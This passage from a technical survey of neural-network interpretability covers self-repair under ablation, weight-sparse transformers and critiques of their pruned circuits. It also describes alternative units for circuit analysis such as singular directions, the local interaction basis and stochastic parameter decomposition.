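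A few neurons often account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer repaired 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that help vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change slightly after an ablation and largely cancel each other out, and a list of the strongest responders would miss these weak changes.

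Rushing and Nanda think repair does only limited damage to the search for circuits. Important parts tend to have much larger effects than unimportant ones, so they still stand out after substantial repair. Judgments about parts near the cutoff are less reliable, since one part may fall below it only because it has a better backup than another. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

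### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or neuron, because the model normalises the final vector before calculating the logits. Suppose this vector has a length of 10 and an experimenter removes a component of length 6 that is perpendicular to the rest. By Pythagoras, the remaining vector has a length of 8. The model now divides by 8 instead of 10, so after normalisation the remaining components are 10/8 = 1.25 times as large as they would have been without the removal.

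Rushing and Nanda express the effect on the correct token's logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal. Let the original logit be 8.0 and let the removed component contribute 2.0 of it. The change is then 0.25 × 8.0 − 1.25 × 2.0 = −0.5. Three quarters of the loss seems to have been repaired, although all the other parts produced exactly what they had before. If the original logit had been 12.0, it would have risen by 0.5, and a useful component would have looked harmful.

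Much smaller changes in length still matter. If the divisor ratio is 1.02, the original logit is 15.0 and the head contributes 0.5, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, so the 2% change hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head had its strongest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, in 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and in all cases when they replaced it with zeros. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it. Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the normalisation after these heads could have responded to the change.

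They estimate that in many layers normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere they say it accounts for up to 30% of all self-repair. They warn that such percentages are hard to measure, so the figure is only rough. An experimenter can prevent this compensation by holding the divisor at its original value, but the result then no longer describes what the altered model would do.

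### When removals do not add up

Removing one head at a time is especially misleading when heads back each other up. Suppose removing either head A or head B alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats, but removing both raises it by 2.0, which cuts the probability of the right token to roughly one seventh of its original value. A researcher who discards every head whose removal raises the loss by less than 0.15 nats would discard both and expect the loss to rise by only 0.2.

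Kadem and Zheng raised this difficulty about redundant heads. Removing A does 0.1 of damage if B is present and 1.9 if B is already gone. Averaging over the two orders of removal assigns each head 1.0. These values add up to the right total, but removing either head never does 1.0 of damage in an actual experiment.

Removing two parts separately and then together does give some information about how they are related:

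| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Each can replace the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Steps in one chain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the chain, the second removal has no further effect because the first has already stopped the computation. These patterns are only a guide, because the loss is a non-linear function of the logits. Even if two contributions to a logit are separate, their effects on the loss may not add up exactly.

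Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small is feasible, but there are 487,344 groups of three. The three name movers in the indirect-object circuit show that groups of this size can matter. For weak connections, it is more practical to remove a large group at once, as Turner and colleagues did with virtual weights. This shows whether the network can do without the group, but it doesn't identify which members depend on each other.

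### Which claims each test can support

A small effect supports a different claim in each kind of test:

| Test | What a small effect supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or slight change | The output is insensitive near the model's usual state | A larger change crosses into another stable region |
| Removing one part | The model can manage without it on these texts | The intact model uses it, and another part takes over |
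| Removing one part while later parts and the divisor stay fixed | The part adds little to the output directly | It acts through later parts |
| Removing a whole group | The model can manage without the group on these texts | Helpful and harmful members cancel |

None of these results shows that a module is isolated, because they all measure the model's output. A part outside the module could change the activations inside it, and a later part could compensate, leaving the output unchanged. A better test would disturb the outside parts by about as much as they vary on real text and check whether the activations inside the module change.

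Patrawala and colleagues come close to this by scaling one layer and measuring the next, and they find that neighbouring layers are not isolated from each other. They varied the size of the change but always scaled an entire layer. Subramanian and colleagues tested single weights, but only by setting them to zero. We therefore can't tell from these results how far one could reduce a super weight before the model fails, or whether the next layer would correct a change to a single head as strongly as it does a change to a whole layer.

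## Training networks with few connections

The methods described so far try to identify which connections matter in a network that has already been trained. Researchers can instead train a network with few connections, which leaves much less to interpret. The main example is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025).

### Holding most weights at zero

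Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Training still calculated an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a connection could return if its next update made it one of the largest.

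An L2 penalty encourages a network to spread a signal over many tiny weights, but a network with a small, fixed number of connections has too few to do this. The limit also gives a special role to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls channels. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but here it would turn a few nonzero weights into many, so the model has to use the channels as they are.

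In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that training a network with few connections is a very straightforward way to be sure that its interactions are sparse and include no interference weights. This holds only if one treats the neurons and channels as the features. The paper reports that, for more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons or channels that also do other work, though much less than in dense models.

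### A circuit for closing quotation marks

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave every node a switch that, when off, freezes the node at its average over the training data. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or one block's read from or write to a channel of the stream. They then trained the switches, with the model's weights fixed, to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low. The usual target was a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

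In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active on either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. Its query at the last token is practically constant, so it attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening mark.
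3. The head copies the type of mark to the last token and raises the logit of the matching one.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, which leaves 32 that could carry influence between them and something outside the circuit, in either direction. These are few enough to examine one by one, whereas a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections to the residual stream.

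The account is slightly less accurate outside the task. When the researchers held the head's query constant on all the training data, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. Variation in the query, which the account omits, is therefore responsible for about 18% of the head's effect on the loss.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is above a threshold. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both errors occurred, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. But this circuit is harder to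 isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without data chosen for the task.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Removing only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

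Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest units on current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

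If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the training loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss. But OpenAI's researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. When Gao announced the work, he thought it unlikely that anyone would use the method to train frontier models directly.

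### Bridges to a dense model

Studying a sparse model trained from scratch explains only how that model works. To connect a sparse model to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues trained it alongside "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before every attention and MLP block. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained the sparse model to keep the hybrids' predictions close to the dense model's.

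The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second task, they shifted a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply.

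These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information in a direction the bridge can find. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses the information through the same connections, which a modular explanation would need. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

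Drori then checked whether the circuits describe what the full models do, and found several signs that they don't. The first test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The ordinary version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few.

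The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task also doesn't show how the full model finds the name. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the circuit the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because pruning kept only value channels that respond to names. The full model can't use this shortcut because it also has the other value channels.

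Some nodes even change meaning between the circuit and the full model. In the circuit for question marks, one node is negative on questions and near zero on other sentences, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question.

The pruned circuits failed most seriously on new inputs. In a simplified version of the name task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two people in the sentences used for pruning always had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name also gave the right answer. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it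 almost none. These circuits had followed the wrong rule, which their scores on the original sentences did not reveal.

### How pruning can create the circuit it finds

Pruning searches for a set of nodes that performs well after all the other nodes are frozen. Because it adjusts all the nodes' switches together, it can benefit from removing nodes that normally cancel each other.

Suppose that after a woman's name, five nodes change the logit of "when" relative to "is" by +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and that the signs reverse after a man's name. In the full model these contributions add up to zero, so its output favours neither word. If the search keeps only the first two nodes, the difference is 3.0 after a woman's name and −3.0 after a man's. The circuit then gives a probability of 95% to the answer that the nonsense task counts as correct. Both nodes exist in the full model, but the circuit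 behaves this way only because the search removed the nodes that cancelled their effect.

Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit seem complete when it lacks many weak contributions. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 4.0 in a final vector of length 10. After normalisation, the component in that direction is 0.4 of the vector's length. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 0.4, but if pruning has also shrunk the final vector to a length of 1.0, the normalised component is again 0.4, even though 90% of the contributions are missing. Drori found that the final vector was smaller in pruned models. Holding the normalisation divisors at their values in the full model made circuits much larger at the same loss. On same-gender sentences, this improved the circuits from one model but made those from a smaller model worse, so it isn't a complete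 solution.

### What the criticism leaves standing

Drori's conclusion applies only to the pruning method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is promising. Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average, because zero gave smaller circuits in Drori's tests. Drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post, apparently a member of the original team, reported that averages had usually given smaller circuits in their experiments. The commenter also called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour "very crisp".

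Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness, such as replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its activation on any other text. But they argued that freezing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should do harm much more often than they help. This is reasonable for nodes removed at random, but less convincing for nodes that an optimiser has chosen because removing them helps. The nonsense task shows how far such a search can go, at least when the removed nodes are set to zero.

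Their bracket-counting circuit is better supported, because the full model made the errors it predicted. Drori's failed circuits made wrong predictions about the full model on new sentences. Checking a circuit's predictions against the full model is therefore more informative than scoring the circuit again on the sentences used for pruning.

Another reply proposed changing the pruning so that an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to remove and which to leave running, to make the loss as high as possible. In the example with five nodes, it would restore the −1 and −2, and the circuit's accuracy would fall to chance. The adversary needs some restrictions, such as having to make the same choice for a whole batch of texts. Otherwise, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

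Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by not pruning a circuit. They set one nonzero MLP weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed, such as "a word after a quotation mark". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also could not cover more than half of all tokens, and its average score had to remain high enough on ten new samples of text.

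| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because Drori trained both models on the same stories. They are good evidence that sparse training makes individual connections easier to understand, despite the problems with pruning. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail the test. Among those with a larger effect on the loss, only about a quarter pass. Each rule describes when a weight matters on its own, so the method also cannot find groups of weights that matter only in combination.

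### Charging for long connections

Gao and colleagues limit how many connections a network has, but not which parts they link. Filan and colleagues found that having few connections doesn't guarantee modules, and Golechha and colleagues got around this by choosing the clusters in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let the modules form by themselves. They place the neurons at points in space, as in a brain, and charge for the length of each connection:

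$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two connected neurons, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty applies to each neuron's constant offset. If neighbouring layers are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.5 to the neuron directly opposite has a penalty of 0.05 before scaling by $\lambda$. The same weight to a neuron 1.5 further along the layer has a penalty of 0.80, because $d_{ij}$ is the sum of the distances along the two axes.

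Gradual changes to the weights can leave two strongly connected neurons stuck far apart. To fix this, about every 200 steps the method tries swapping important neurons, along with all their connections, with others in the same layer. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, so the method keeps any swap that shortens the connections.

On a problem with two outputs that depend on separate inputs, the network split into two parallel parts. On addition that wraps around at 59, it formed three. These three parts are easy to see but don't work independently. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the part. Liu and colleagues think the three combine their answers in something like a vote. Someone interpreting the network could study each part separately but would still have to explain how they combine.

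The training mainly shrinks the weights of long connections and of connections that contribute little, without setting them exactly to zero. Liu and colleagues note that their diagrams look sparse because the lines for very small weights are too thin to see. In one small test, their networks tolerated the deletion of small weights better than networks trained with an ordinary L1 penalty, so most of those weights were probably dispensable there.

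Performance fell modestly or not at all. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on three other tasks stayed at 100%. The error on one formula rose elevenfold but remained small. These results all come from newly trained toy networks. Liu and colleagues ask whether a large language model could be fine-tuned in the same way, but they did not try it.

### Transcoders with few connections

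Another approach leaves the original model unchanged and removes connections from its explanation. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori, writing as jacobcd52, tried this on Pythia-70m to remove the many weak connections that link each feature to earlier ones.

Drori trained cross-layer transcoders for the MLP blocks and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs. A mask kept or deleted each virtual weight between their features, with a penalty for each weight kept. An extra training term kept each feature's activation close to what it would have been had the feature read the original model's activations directly. Without this term, the features could have reproduced the model's activations through completely different computations. Unlike filters based on how often features are active together, the mask can keep an inhibitory connection, because it keeps any weight that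 helps reproduce the activations.

The model's weights stay the same, so it loses no performance, but the explanation is inaccurate. The error fell as the mask kept more connections, but even with every connection kept, it stayed well above that of ordinary transcoders and autoencoders, because each layer's errors feed into the next. Many features also never became active. One feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts, although a single feature for "of" would have been enough. Drori doubted that the result gave much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of standard autoencoders, and expected a clear benefit only below about 20 connections per feature.

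In principle, this explains an existing model, but only partly, because the replacement copies its attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original instead of explaining them. The cross-layer transcoders it is built on may also misdescribe the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network with a known solution, that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

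### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained model and remove connections between tokens. In ordinary attention, every token receives at least a little from every earlier token, because the softmax function never gives a share of exactly zero. Draye and colleagues multiply each share by a gate that is either 0 or 1, and the query and key determine the probability that it is open. They then fine-tune the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss at or below a chosen limit:

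$$\min \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$ and $\tau$ is the limit on the loss. The training procedure raises the pressure to close gates when the loss is below $\tau$ and lowers it when the loss is above $\tau$.

The target loss was 3.50 nats for GPT-2 small, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so GPT-2 small gives the right token roughly 2% less probability than before, and OLMo-7B roughly 4% less. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its connections between tokens, which is fewer than ten per head on a text of 64 tokens, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

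Circuits also became smaller. When GPT-2 small copied a sequence of letters, the original model needed 61 heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer, while the sparse one needed 9. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

This takes much less compute than training with sparse weights, and it works on a far larger model. But it leaves the weight matrices dense, so a head can still pick up weak signals from many earlier parts of the model at any token it attends to. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in ordinary attention is redundant. Fine-tuning could also have moved the work of many heads into a few, because the procedure constrains the model's predictions but not how it computes them. The nine heads therefore explain how the fine-tuned model copies letters,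 but the original model may still do it with contributions from all 61.

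## Dividing the network into other units

A network may also look denser than it is because researchers describe it in the wrong units. Turner and colleagues leaned towards this view, suggesting that new units would help more than a better ranking of connections. If they are right, researchers could eliminate most of a network's connections by dividing it into different units, without changing the network itself.

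### Removing connections by changing coordinates

Take a layer that multiplies its input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both outputs depend on both inputs, so there are four connections. Now describe every vector by how far it extends along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) instead of along the original axes. In these coordinates, the same layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

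and two of the four connections have disappeared. The function hasn't changed. In the original coordinates, the input (3, 1) gives (7, 5). In the new ones, the input is (2.83, 1.41) and the output is (8.49, 1.41), which translates back to (7, 5).

The singular value decomposition makes any matrix diagonal, provided the inputs and outputs can have different coordinates. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and at most 768 are nonzero in the new coordinates. This works even for a matrix of random numbers, so a sparse description of one matrix is no evidence of modules.

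Doing this for a whole network is much harder because several matrices share the same vectors. If another layer multiplies the original coordinates by 3 and 1, its matrix is diagonal in those coordinates but becomes the full matrix $W$ in the new ones. The change would remove two connections from one layer and add two to the other. Activation functions cause a similar problem because they act on individual neurons. A function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In the new coordinates, it turns (0, 1.41) into (0.71, 0.71), so the second coordinate now affects the first. Better units would therefore have to suit many matrices and non-linear functions at once.

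### Singular directions inside heads and MLPs

Merullo and colleagues used singular directions to find narrow channels between heads. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use them as units in place of whole heads and MLP blocks. They split up each head's combined query-key and value-output matrices in GPT-2 small, as well as the input and output matrices of each MLP. Each direction $k$ gets a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. With the model's weights fixed, they train the masks to minimise

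$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_M) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where $p$ and $p_M$ are the predictions of the original and the masked model. The second term pushes the masks towards zero. In most of the matrices, lowering a mask replaces part of the direction's input with its input on a corrupted prompt. In the query-key matrices, it only weakens the direction.

On the indirect-object task, Ahmad and colleagues masked out 91% of the directions, which gave a KL divergence of 0.21 and lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. On a task that requires choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, masking out 97% lowered accuracy only from 77% to 75%. On a task that requires completing a year with a later one, the masked model's exact-match score was 33%. Several years are acceptable answers, so a mismatch isn't always an error, but the masked model is clearly not a close copy of the original.

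These percentages can make the remaining structure seem smaller than it is. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 such directions, so if the 9% applies to the whole model, the indirect-object task still needs roughly 3,200 of them.

The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified for this task generally had high mask values, while components outside the known circuits had values near zero. The directions therefore agree with the earlier circuit but show more of what happens inside each head. L9H6, one of the name movers, contains directions with quite different roles:

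- One separates people and objects from actions. It gives names an average score of +3.5 and words such as "gave" an average of −4.4.
- One highlights names, often more strongly at their first mention.
- One responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other token. Similar directions occur in other heads and on other tasks.

A single head can therefore perform several functions, and several heads can contribute to the same function. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that computation in transformers is distributed and compositional rather than strictly modular, with overlapping functions in shared subspaces. This is a good argument against treating heads as modules. It doesn't rule out modules made of directions, because the researchers analysed each matrix separately and didn't measure how the directions interact.

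The researchers did show that some directions can control the output. Giving the gender-related directions their usual values for the opposite pronoun reversed nearly all of the model's choices between "he" and "she". But the researchers also amplified these directions, in one test by a factor of 20, so the result doesn't show how much they contribute at their normal strength.

More fundamentally, the decomposition depends only on the weights of one matrix, so its directions may not match the functions the network uses. Sometimes the directions aren't unique. If a matrix stretches every vector in a plane by the same amount, any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid. Singular directions are also always perpendicular, and there can't be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, which is a problem if the network stores its features in superposition. Ahmad and colleagues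 acknowledge that the link between singular directions and meaningful functions lacks a formal justification.

### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, chose coordinates using the data and the next layer as well. They wanted features that interact with as few features in the next layer as possible, and they assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The method works as follows:

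1. Record a layer's activations on many inputs. Drop the directions in which they hardly vary, and rescale the others to have equal variance.
2. Starting from the output and working backwards, calculate on each input how a small change in every remaining direction would affect each feature of the next layer. Stack the results for all inputs into one large matrix and use its singular vectors as the new directions. Drop any that have practically no effect on the next layer.
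3. Measure the interaction between each pair of features in neighbouring layers, using gradients averaged along a path from zero to the actual activation. Then remove the weakest interactions until the model's performance drops below a set limit.

Steps 1 and 2 remove two of the forms of degeneracy described earlier. In step 2, the singular vectors give the sparsest possible interactions on a single input, but the best coordinates differ between inputs. Using one set for the whole dataset is a guess, and Bushnaq and colleagues have not proven that it always gives the sparsest result.

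The researchers compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which chooses directions only by how much the activations vary. On a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, the new basis always needed fewer interactions than PCA. About 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although 3,600 are possible between the hidden layers. In each layer, a single direction accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles, whereas PCA spread it over several directions. When the researchers corrected that direction's value on each image, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of it.

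In five transformers trained on modular addition, the new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. A clustering algorithm found groups that separated the parts of the calculation in only some of the models. The researchers picked the clearest example by hand and adjusted a clustering setting to suit it.

The method largely failed on language models, where Bushnaq and colleagues found no evidence of modules. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in a layer while increasing the loss by less than 0.1 nats, but PCA did almost as well. Removing 95% of the interactions between two sets of 768 directions would still leave about 29,000. The first four directions in the middle of the model tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others they looked at made little sense. One responded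 most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its weaker responses.

The results were better for a much smaller language model, perhaps because the researchers used more data to calculate its basis. But they didn't think an improvement of that size would make GPT-2 small much easier to understand. They suspected the assumption about the number of features was wrong, in which case no rotation could give every feature its own coordinate.

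### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can include parts of many neurons, heads and layers. The matrix from the beginning of this section, for example, splits into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

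On the input (1, 1), the right-hand component produces (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the output. On (1, −1), the same is true of the left-hand component. Each input needs only one component, even though every weight in $W$ takes part in both calculations.

These two components come from the singular value decomposition, but parameter decomposition can also produce more components than a matrix has dimensions. Consider the earlier example of three features that share two dimensions. The matrix that writes them is

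$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular value decomposition finds only two directions in the shared space, and because their strengths are equal here, the choice of directions is arbitrary. One can instead split the matrix into three components, each containing one column and zeros elsewhere. These components add up to the original matrix, and an input with only one feature needs only one of them.

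Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition to find such components automatically. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. The aim is to collect those weights into one component that matters only when the network uses the fact. Training adjusts all the components together to meet three requirements:

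- **Faithfulness.** The components must add up to the original weights. The penalty is the average squared difference between their sum and those weights.
- **Minimality.** Each input should need few components. The method estimates every component's influence on the output with gradients, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and penalises any difference from the original output.
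- **Simplicity.** Each component should use as few directions and layers as possible. The penalty adds up the singular values of its matrices, each raised to a power between 0 and 1.

The power in the simplicity penalty makes it favour fewer directions. A component with two singular values of 1.0 has the same total squared weight as one with a single value of 1.41, so a penalty on squared weights would not favour either. With a power of 0.5, the penalty is 2.0 for the first component and 1.19 for the second.

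The method recovered the known components, with a small error, in three kinds of toy network. The first stored features in superposition, and the method found a component for each feature. The second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its computations over several layers. These components must account for the model's weights as well as its behaviour, unlike a circuit that only has to reproduce the behaviour.

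The method was impractical for language models because every component was as large as the whole network. For a model with 67 million parameters, 10,000 components would require 670 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues say the method also needs better attributions and less sensitivity to training settings.

### From gradients to random removals

Its 2025 successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduces the cost by dividing each weight matrix separately. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who extended this method, write a matrix as

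$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Specifying a subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes only 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, and researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components.

The method also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay on, while one with an importance of 0 should be completely or partly removable, whatever happens to the other unimportant ones. Training tests this by weakening the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts.

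Removing everything unimportant at once would be a much weaker test, and even Drori's nonsense circuits passed a similar one. The stricter test also rules out a lookup table with a separate subcomponent for every text, because switching on the subcomponents for other texts would ruin the output.

Researchers tried stochastic decomposition mainly on toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small. Random removals can easily miss harmful combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added an adversary. It repeatedly adjusts how much each unimportant subcomponent is weakened, with the aim of making the predictions as wrong as possible. Training then makes the decomposition more resistant to these attacks.

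### A language model in 10,000 pieces

In May 2026, the team, most of whose core members work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, a token required 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. The table shows the loss with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

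| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

On a typical token, 98% of the subcomponents have zero importance. Leaving them out raises the loss by 0.23 nats, so the model gives the right token roughly 20% less probability. That increase is modest for how much is removed, but the original model had already reached this higher loss after an eighth of its training, so the discarded subcomponents may include much of what it learned later.

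The pieces also show that heads are poor units for this model. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on almost every token, and together they direct the attention of several heads to recent tokens. When the Goodfire researchers removed the interaction between the two, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Someone studying only the main previous-token head would have missed part of the mechanism.

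The decomposition did worse in adversarial tests, which searched for the most harmful way to weaken the subcomponents it marks as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Weakening the right combination of these subcomponents can therefore change the output completely.

It is unclear how much this matters. An adversary can remove only the negative half of a group of weak inputs that normally cancel, but ordinary text may never do so. The researchers accept that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, since it could exclude good decompositions, but they don't know how much resistance is enough. They suggest requiring resistance to removals that someone would realistically make, and they think their decomposition can still improve considerably.

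Their analysis of "The princess lost her crown" shows that a few subcomponents can pass a weaker test of sufficiency but fail a stricter one. After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Without an adversary, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had six subcomponents and raised the probability to 90%. Four carried information about gender from "princess", and two detected the verb. The same six also predicted "her" when the sentence began with "The lady". But when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

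When the search included the adversary, the circuit had 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was still 44%. The six subcomponents are a real part of the computation, but without the rest they can't prevent the model from predicting other words. The researchers traced the two main pathways but did not try to explain the whole circuit. A complete account of this prediction seems to need at least 25 times as many subcomponents as the six.

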